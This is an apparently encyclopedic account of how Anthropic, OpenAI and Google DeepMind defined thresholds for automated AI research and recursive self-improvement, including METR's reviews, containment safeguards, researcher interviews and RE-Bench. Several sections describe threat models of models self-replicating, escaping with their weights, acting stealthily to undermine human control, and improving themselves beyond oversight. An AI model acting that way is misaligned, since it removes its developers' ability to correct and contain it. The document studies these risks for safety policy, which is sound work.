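In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced both levels with one broader category. The category covers systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic said it would test only for AI research for now, because AI research probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess than other fields. It added that automated AI research could by itself lead to all the other dangers in the policy very quickly.

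Anthropic reduced the test to one sentence. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new wording dropped the 35× and 1,000× figures and the links to Epoch, keeping only the choice of years from the 2024 calculation. This avoided false precision, but it also removed the only part of the definition that outsiders could check by calculation.

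The rewrite also removed the researcher condition, two weeks after Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to show that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of AI R&D-4. The company's models were about to reach the threshold it removed, which may or may not have been the reason for the change.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous release, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. The new policy also has a separate category for AI systems that could commit sabotage in important settings such as AI companies. It therefore still covers the danger that Anthropic associated with AI R&D-4 in 2025, but Anthropic no longer has to determine exactly when a model can do a junior researcher's whole job.

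### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Readers soon found the new sentence ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubled the rate at which AI systems improve, or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

AI can speed up researchers' work much more than it speeds up overall progress. In Anthropic's July 2026 example, effective compute grows 9× in a normal year, with 3× from computation and 3× from algorithms. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, and this doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 9× in a year. With the supply of chips still growing 3×, effective compute would grow 27×, which is only one and a half times the normal rate of progress. To reach the doubled rate of 81× with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27×, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress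 in one.

Even this assumes that doubling the researchers' output doubles the progress they make. Davidson's model has a penalty for running research in parallel, and the chips available for experiments may limit all researchers. Anthropic also notes that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company could therefore report, without contradicting itself, that its staff get several times as much done with AI and that it remains below the threshold.

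### The threshold of July 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic's threshold again had two conditions, either of which was enough to cross it. The first is met if Anthropic determines that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. For example, if those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would count. This condition resembles the researcher condition of 2024 but is far harder to meet, because the models have to replace the whole research staff, not just its most junior member.

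The second way is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic now requires several things to be true at once:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to a larger staff or more chips.
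- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Requiring a plausible cause closes a gap in the 2024 definition, which a surge in spending alone could have met. The last requirement brings the threshold closer to Good's original argument than any earlier version. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admitted that the idea had proved difficult to turn into a test.

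The July revision also settled whether to measure acceleration against the past trend or against a world without AI tools. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed from 9× a year to 3×, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, and that AI tools brought it back to 9×. AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. If other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may simply continue. This approach is sensible for a policy concerned with runaway growth, but it is less reassuring as a measure of dependence on AI, because a company in this position would already be relying on its models for half of its progress.

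The 2024 baseline was Epoch's public estimate for the whole field over six named years. The 2026 definition replaces it with Anthropic's judgement of its own fastest period and of what would have happened without AI, and the evidence for both is largely private.

Anthropic still has security projects and logging planned for when a model crosses the threshold. The company must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model if it has removed important information from the public version.

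### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

By its next report, in August, the company was much closer to the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI help had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR received a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low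 risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

According to Zinner's (2026) newsletter article on the findings, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic had written that its leading indicators showed acceleration by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private report that the factor was 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

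The difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is too small to measure. With a baseline of 9× a year, an acceleration of 1.97 gives growth of about 76×, compared with 81× at the threshold. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress alone changes a year's growth by far more than that. The cause of the 2025 speed-up is also disputed. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced it, but believed its models had been a key reason the faster trend had continued.

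While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its listing papers on 2 November to warn investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the company did not then expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. Zinner reports that Anthropic amended the papers again on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold.

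Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out with a safety report dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an acceleration it expects. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its research staff, so the company must have crossed the threshold through acceleration.

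Acting on a forecast allows an earlier response, because by the time tests of new models show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR withhold forecasts for future models, on the grounds that confidential information could help competitors.

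On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

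A waiting period lengthens each cycle of self-improvement but does not change how much the model gains in it. Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction using Fermi's reactor. If a company released a new generation every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about an eighth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by half to three quarters.

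## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind arrived at their own categories

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both covered automated AI research in their safety policies before Anthropic set a threshold for it in October 2024. OpenAI included it in December 2023 as part of a category called model autonomy, and Google DeepMind gave it a separate heading in May 2024. People from all three companies had jointly listed it as a danger in May 2023, before any company had published such a policy.

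### A joint list of dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) urged developers to test their models for abilities that could lead to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

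Their list has nine capabilities, most of which are means of attack or influence, such as hacking, weapons acquisition and persuasion. One is "AI development", which a model might show by building new AI systems from scratch, by adapting existing models to do better at dangerous tasks, or by making the people who build potentially dangerous AI much more productive. The last of these is the easiest, since a good coding assistant could do it without designing anything itself.

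The danger in this entry is that a model helps somebody make another dangerous model, which is close to the worry about thieves in Anthropic's notes four months later. It doesn't depend on a feedback loop. The paper also leaves out "structural risks", which depend on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model reveal little about them. A general speed-up of AI progress would also be hard to detect with such tests.

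The paper lists "self-proliferation" separately from AI development. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of a developer's systems, earning money and renting computers to run other AI systems. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for this ability, but the paper describes no test for AI development and cites no source for that entry.

The paper came out of discussions among people who went on to shape the policies. It thanks Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, for comments, along with the participants in a one-day workshop on dangerous capability tests in February 2023, which co-author Jade Leung of OpenAI helped organise. The paper also recommended that developers write internal policies for acting on test results. The category is difficult to credit to any single company or evaluator because the likely candidates were already talking to one another.

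### OpenAI's plans for an automated researcher

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI had already written about AI that speeds up its own development. It thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans, could bring major changes surprisingly quickly if it could "accelerate its own progress", and that even a transition that began slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. OpenAI also thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

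"Takeoff" is the forecasters' word, but it could have come from inside OpenAI, where Christiano was working when he published "Takeoff speeds" in 2018. Outsiders also saw the 2023 text before publication. One of them reports in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft and received comments on it. This does not show that anyone outside OpenAI suggested the passage on takeoff.

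In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company could run on a vast scale. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027.

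Research on making a model safe uses many of the same skills as research on making it more capable, and OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem". An automated researcher good enough for safety work would therefore probably be good enough to speed up AI development. The company's safety plan depended on this ability, which its own policy listed as dangerous five months later. The plan also shows that senior staff already expected AI to do AI research within a few years, so they did not need an evaluator to tell them it was possible.

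### Model autonomy in the first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model from low to critical in every category, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

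OpenAI gave two reasons for worrying about autonomy. A model that can act alone lets people run misuse on a large scale and adapt when somebody tries to stop it. Autonomy is also a prerequisite for a model to copy out its own weights, acquire resources or improve itself. OpenAI could therefore put replication and research in one category, since a model needs to work for a long time without help to do either. The category nevertheless contained two sets of conditions:

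| Level | Survival and replication | Engineering and research |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes single actions when told to | Takes single actions when told to |
| Medium | Chains many actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Completes well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase |
| High | No condition | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a real company codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
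| Critical | Survives and replicates profitably with minimal instruction, or escapes with its weights despite current security | Conducts AI research fully autonomously |

From medium upwards, a model needed to meet the conditions in only one column. A model that could improve OpenAI's training code but couldn't rent a server would have counted as high, but the high level had no condition for replication. OpenAI counted research ability as high because, it said, open-ended research tasks offer "an immediate speedup for AI research". In the text that introduced the threshold, it also said it did not think this amounted to an explosion, because the model might not be able to sustain the improvements and would still be limited by the computing power it could get.

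The framework's example of critical research ability was finding and validating, without help, a method that halves the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI estimates that the whole field takes about eight months to achieve the same reduction through better algorithms. The framework warns of an intelligence explosion at this level, and a footnote adds that a burst of gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them". Ten months later, Anthropic gave this argument from speed as a reason for its own category.

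The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the policy but thought its High threshold for autonomy and its Critical thresholds in general were too high.

OpenAI said it chose its categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would have to set off. It grouped some risks together for operational efficiency and to keep the list short, and it called its thresholds speculative. Combining research and replication was therefore partly an administrative convenience, and the two had little in common. OpenAI's sample tests included whether a model could buy server space, whether it could complete freelance jobs, and whether it could find ways to make pretraining more efficient.

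### Self-improvement as a separate category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, meaning that OpenAI sets thresholds for it and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards severe harm without human direction) became research categories, for which the company promised only further study. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework, leaving three tracked categories. AI research, previously one condition within a category, was now one of the three.

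OpenAI gave five criteria for tracking a danger. The path to severe harm must be plausible, the ability must be measurable, the harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI judged that self-improvement qualified because it could bring "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with severe consequences that are hard to predict. It added that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for replication, and that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough.

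This is a debatable application of the criteria. The harm from a self-copying model that commits crimes to pay for its servers is easier to describe than the harm from faster research. If the consequences of faster research are hard to predict, it is also hard to show that they meet a threshold measured in deaths and dollars. The case for a self-improvement category rests mainly on the claim that the harm could not be undone, because faster research could produce every other danger before safeguards were ready.

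The two thresholds are as follows:

- **High.** The model's impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
- **Critical.** The model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The company offers two signs, either of which is enough. One is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The other is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

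OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks instead of twenty at five times the speed. This is a much bigger acceleration than the doubling Anthropic used.

The acceleration must last several months to count. Three months at five times the speed equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, so by the time OpenAI could confirm that a model had crossed the line in this way, the models it was meant to prepare for might already exist. OpenAI called the sustained acceleration a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one. It also promised extreme caution with models that it only forecasts will reach critical, which would help if the forecasts are good.

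The safeguards for self-improvement are also unusual. When a model reaches the high level for biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release. At the high level for self-improvement, it requires only security controls, chiefly against theft of the weights. OpenAI described this level as the point by which it should have made much of the investment in security and safety research needed at the critical level. It committed to halt further development at critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

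The new version credits other companies more than the first one did. OpenAI wrote that Meta's policy had partly informed its five criteria, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. Neither credit concerns self-improvement. Meta is very unlikely to be the source of that category, since its policy treats automated AI research only as something that might make a model better at other dangerous tasks. Anthropic is a more likely influence. Six months earlier, in that updated policy, it had replaced its replication trigger with a checkpoint and given AI research a full threshold.

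### The research intern and the rewrite of 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. When OpenAI classed its model Astra as critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 update as the framework in force.

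A few days later OpenAI announced that it had achieved one of its research goals, an "automated research intern". This is its name for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports some of the supporting data. Between January and August, researchers gave coding agents longer and more complex tasks, mostly in implementation and experiments and rarely in high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

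An intern sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's high threshold, but the names don't show which is harder to reach. The threshold depends on how much researchers gain from the model, not how rarely they have to help it. Human engineers also ask questions, and an agent that needs occasional correction may still be as useful as a good assistant, especially if a researcher can run many at once. Because the intern announcement and the threshold use different criteria, a company could build the intern without knowing clearly whether it had reached the threshold.

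OpenAI was more definite about the critical end of the scale. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a post from the same month in which the company wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". OpenAI thought nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely, because people could lose practical control over how AI develops. The quoted words describe what is happening, but the critical threshold is about what a model can do. A capable model might not be improving itself simply because the company doesn't let it.

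OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate warning at the same time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. According to Kumari, Pachocki suggested that frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's might have to become mandated standards, possibly with outside auditors or governments involved.

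OpenAI still wants to automate research. *Built for broad benefit* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals and reports an internal belief that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. As in 2023, OpenAI's reason is that solving alignment will need AI systems working alongside people. A company with this goal has to treat its own plan as both a danger and a remedy, and its policy can only control the order in which things happen.

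Some of the safeguards OpenAI published in November 2026 are for containing models during research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures would help contain a model that did much of OpenAI's research, whichever threshold it had crossed.

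### Google DeepMind's levels and hyperbolic growth

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development. METR reproduced the definitions in the November 2024 edition of its survey. Google DeepMind described the research category as the risk that people would misuse models that accelerate AI progress, which could lead to the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models. It set two levels:

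- **Level 1.** The model could significantly accelerate research at a leading AI company if widely used there, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could accelerate other research groups by a comparable amount.
- **Level 2.** The model could automate the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities".

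Level 1 is close to the doubled rate of progress that Anthropic chose five months later. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At three times that pace, they would make it about 22 times as efficient each year (2.8³). If computation still grew 4.2× a year, effective compute would grow about 92× a year instead of 12×, leaving aside gains from post-training. That is about 1.8 times the normal rate of progress.

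In exponential growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so in the model the quantity becomes infinite by a definite date. Suppose that a capability *A* starts at 1 and its yearly growth rate is 10% multiplied by *A*. Then d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A*², and the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), with *t* in years. *A* reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, 8 after eight years and nine months, and infinity after ten. If the growth rate stayed at 10%, *A* would be only about 2.7 by then. Real systems would run into some limit first, but a company that expects this kind of growth can't plan its safety work by extrapolating last year's progress.

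Google DeepMind therefore knew the feedback argument and used it to support a concern about misuse. It explained that a level 2 model could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach capabilities beyond every other threshold in the framework. At level 1, it worried that malicious actors would use the model to develop cutting-edge AI themselves. Both explanations are closer to the 2023 paper's entry on AI development than to OpenAI's fear that a system would overtake its own developer.

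Version 3.0 of the framework, in force in December 2025, has different levels, which METR quotes in its later edition. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it could replace "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

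Each change has a drawback. The new acceleration level requires an observed speedup, whereas the old one required only a forecast that AI "could" cause one. An observation is easier to verify but comes too late to prevent the acceleration. The new level also drops the factor of three, so Google DeepMind has to decide what counts as "substantially" faster. The automation level no longer requires AI to be much cheaper than people, which makes it easier to reach, but "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean every team in the company, which is a demanding test, or just one. Neither definition mentions hyperbolic growth any more.

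Google DeepMind also moved the research levels out of the misuse group and into their own group, alongside misuse and misalignment, although its short description of the research category still refers to misuse. It replaced the old autonomy category with illustrative levels, under misalignment, for whether a model can understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave replication less prominence and kept automated research.

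### How METR's survey recorded a common category

In its 2024 survey, METR compared the three companies' definitions under four headings: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication. Google DeepMind's definitions fit easily because the company already had separate categories for research and autonomy. OpenAI's definition of critical autonomy covered both autonomous research and replication in one sentence, so METR split the sentence and quoted each part under its own heading.

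OpenAI made the same division in its policy five months after that edition. The survey may have encouraged the change, but so may Anthropic's new policy or OpenAI's experience running its own tests. OpenAI does not credit METR on this point.

The common heading makes the companies look more alike than they were. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote mainly about misuse, OpenAI about a runaway process and Anthropic about the pace of development. METR's summary combined these into one danger, the growth or proliferation of capabilities faster than people can ensure oversight. A company that later consulted METR's survey would have found one recognised danger with one explanation, although the companies' own documents had given several.

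There is good evidence that later policies borrowed wording from earlier ones. METR's 2025 edition quotes Microsoft's critical level as a model that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind had used the same words for its level 2 in 2024, before Microsoft had published a framework. Two companies are very unlikely to arrive at the same thirteen words independently, so this is strong evidence of the third grade, shared content. Microsoft could have taken the wording directly from Google DeepMind or from METR's survey, which printed it in full.

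The start-up Magic, which already had a policy in 2024, refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's October 2024 threshold uses almost the same phrase, without the word "compute". One company probably borrowed it from the other, or both took it from a third source, but the wording alone doesn't show which.

By December 2025, METR had moved replication to a list of dangers that only some policies cover, but it still listed automated AI research among those commonly covered. Governments had also adopted the idea. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists self-improvement as one source of the risk that people lose control of a model.

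### Outside influence and the beliefs of staff

The strongest documentary evidence suggests that OpenAI's 2023 category came from within the company. On the page of the framework where OpenAI warns of an intelligence explosion, the only link is to its own *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI links to ARC Evals in a sentence recognising other organisations that had published responsible scaling policies. This is a citation, the first grade, but for the type of policy, not the danger from AI research. ARC Evals had tested whether models could survive on their own, while OpenAI's high level of autonomy depended on engineering and research alone.

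But some OpenAI staff knew the literature on takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two OpenAI staff who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had studied historical precedents for a fast takeoff and commented on Davidson's draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also commented on that draft, contributed to the superalignment announcement. This is evidence of the fourth grade, shared people. Together with the words "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion", it makes it very unlikely that OpenAI thought of the argument independently. The best explanation is that the company wrote down what its own staff believed, and that some of them had learned it from the literature on takeoff or helped to write that literature.

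The 2025 division of the category is harder to attribute. OpenAI acknowledged Anthropic's updated policy, so it knew a competitor had already made a similar change, but it cited that policy only for its reports. The only evidence of influence on the division itself is resemblance, the fifth grade of evidence. OpenAI's stated reason, that research and replication need different tests, is convincing without any outside influence, because its sample tests for the two had differed from the start.

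The 2023 paper is the most likely source of Google DeepMind's category. It is also the best evidence of what the company's staff believed, since they made up nearly half of its authors. The 2024 framework, like the paper, separates AI research from replication and emphasizes misuse. Together, this evidence of the third and fourth grades suggests continuity within the company, with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center already involved.

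The term "hyperbolic growth" is the clearest sign of outside ideas in Google DeepMind's text. The 2023 paper's entry on AI development does not use it. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, worked at GovAI, which hosted Davidson's talk on takeoff two months before the paper came out, so his model could have reached Google DeepMind through them. But growth economists had long used the term, and anyone who knew their work could have applied it to AI without having read Davidson.

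## Epoch AI's researcher interviews and METR's RE-Bench

Anthropic's 2024 threshold for AI research compares a model with an entry-level researcher, and OpenAI's 2025 one compares it with a mid-career engineer. To apply either, a company needs to know what work these people do and how to test whether a model can do it, but the policies give little detail on this. Epoch AI published a first description of the work in August 2024, and METR published a test of it that November.

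### Eight researchers on their own work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Half had worked on large language models at leading companies or open-source projects, and the rest studied subjects such as post-training and model architecture. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paid for the study.

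The participants described their work as a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it and analyses the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. A bug or an odd result can start a smaller loop before the main experiment can continue. Owen divided the loop into tasks and used the interviews to judge how hard each would be to automate.

| Stage | Task | Difficulty of automating it |
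|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Planning particular experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Making existing code faster or fit for large scale | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Sharing out chips and submitting jobs | Unclear |
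| Running experiments | Watching training runs for faults | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean | Harder |

Six of the eight participants stressed how much depends on planning, although it seems to take up little of their time. Coding and debugging take far longer. One participant thought an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. By the lower formula in Davidson's model, this would make the participant 2.5 times as productive (1/(1 − 0.6)), with no further gain until AI took over some of the remaining work. Owen warned that hours may be a poor guide to the effect of automation, because that effect could vary greatly between research tasks.

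Owen also asked what would happen over the next five years. Two participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected modest help, and one of them thought a 20% to 50% gain in productivity was an optimistic limit. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before hypotheses and analysis.

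The two optimists' predictions look right so far, and progress looks well ahead of schedule. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reports that research staff at leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding. The order of automation that everyone agreed on has held up less well. In some situations AI systems are now better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, a skill close to the planning that Owen's participants thought hardest to automate. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

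The participants' doubts were mostly practical. Four questioned whether agents would be reliable. If an agent tries a new architecture and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake, and checking may take as long as doing the work. Two thought researchers need to know the code well to understand their own results. Three suspected that companies might prefer to use scarce computing power for experiments rather than agents.

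### What the researchers wanted tested

Owen showed the participants two tests that were then under development. In one, an agent replaces a model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation. It then trains the model further and measures the result. In the other, the agent finds a timing fault in code for Nvidia chips. Five participants thought AI that could do work like the first test would significantly speed up research, and six thought the same of the second.

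Their reasons depended on their own jobs. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Another thought the first test covered "hours or days in a multi-month project", and said the worst bugs give a wrong answer without an error message. The two participants who expected least from automation also expected least from an agent that passed the tests. Their doubt was about how useful such models would be, so they may not have expected weaker models than their colleagues did. This is awkward for a safety policy, since a company can measure whether a model passes a test but has to argue about what passing means.

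Five of the eight suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, rather than testing agents that work alone. They also wanted many variants of each task and a way to distinguish an agent's average performance from its best. One suggested splitting the attention task into about 15 steps and grading each. For new tests, participants proposed tedious jobs, such as watching training runs and recreating bugs, and open-ended ones, such as improving a system that already works.

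Owen's study appeared seven weeks before Anthropic set its threshold for AI research. Anthropic never named the outside research behind its threshold, so nothing shows that it used the study. There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced Owen, who cited its 2023 policy and OpenAI's, along with the joint paper of May 2023, as signs that developers were considering research ability in their policies.

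### Seven tasks, 61 experts

METR's test also started from the policies. *RE-Bench* (Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues, 2024) opens its abstract by noting that frontier safety policies highlight the automation of AI research as a capability to anticipate. It adds that few tests for this capability existed, and none that was highly realistic and compared AI directly with people. A year earlier, Anthropic had borrowed ARC Evals' tests of replication for its policy, whereas METR was now building a test to meet a demand the policies had created.

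RE-Bench is short for Research Engineering Benchmark. Its seven tasks, which METR calls environments, are small pieces of open-ended engineering with a numerical score:

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for further training of a model run faster without changing what it does |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast low-level program for a calculation on a graphics chip |
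| Fix Embedding | Restore a language model after somebody has scrambled its table of word representations |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one |
| Restricted Architecture | Build a text-prediction model without some of the usual mathematical operations |
| Finetune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot |
| Rust Scaffolding | Get an older model to solve programming-contest problems, using only prompts and supporting code |

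Each task comes with a working but poor starting solution. METR put all the scores on one scale by giving the starting solution 0 and a strong reference solution 1. For example, if the starting chatbot wins 20% of its comparisons and the reference wins 60%, an attempt that wins 50% scores 0.75. An attempt that beats the reference scores more than 1.

METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, each lasting eight hours, or about ten attempts per task. It then gave the same tasks to agents built on the leading public models of late 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. The comparison depended heavily on the time allowed:

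| Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

For the longer time budgets, such as 32 hours, METR took the best of several shorter attempts that together filled the time. An agent could also divide even a short budget into many quick attempts. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finding a good solution in half an hour. In two hours it can make four attempts, with a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴). In eight hours it can make sixteen, with a 97% chance. After that, further attempts add almost nothing, because the agent keeps repeating what it can do in half an hour, while a person spends the later hours building on what worked in the earlier ones.

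Agents could also produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, at a much lower cost, and one wrote a graphics-chip program that ran faster than any of the experts' programs. Their speed and broad knowledge gave them an advantage when time was short, and the experts needed much of their first two hours to understand the problem.

Keeping the best attempt requires a way to identify it. RE-Bench scores each attempt, but much real research has no such score, so the benchmark probably overstates agents' research ability. It also doesn't measure reliability, as Owen's participants had asked, because the best of many attempts is a poor guide to a typical one. The eight-hour limit matches the upper end of the checkpoint Anthropic had just chosen, which covered tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but this may only reflect the length of a working day.

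### How developers used RE-Bench

METR had built RE-Bench in response to a concern in AI companies' policies, and Google DeepMind used it to apply its own framework. According to the Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025), the company ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two because of limits on internet access. The model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the threshold for AI research.

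OpenAI mostly built its own tests, including MLE-Bench, which uses data-science competitions, and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published research. METR included some RE-Bench tasks in the set it uses to measure time horizons, the length of task an AI system can complete.

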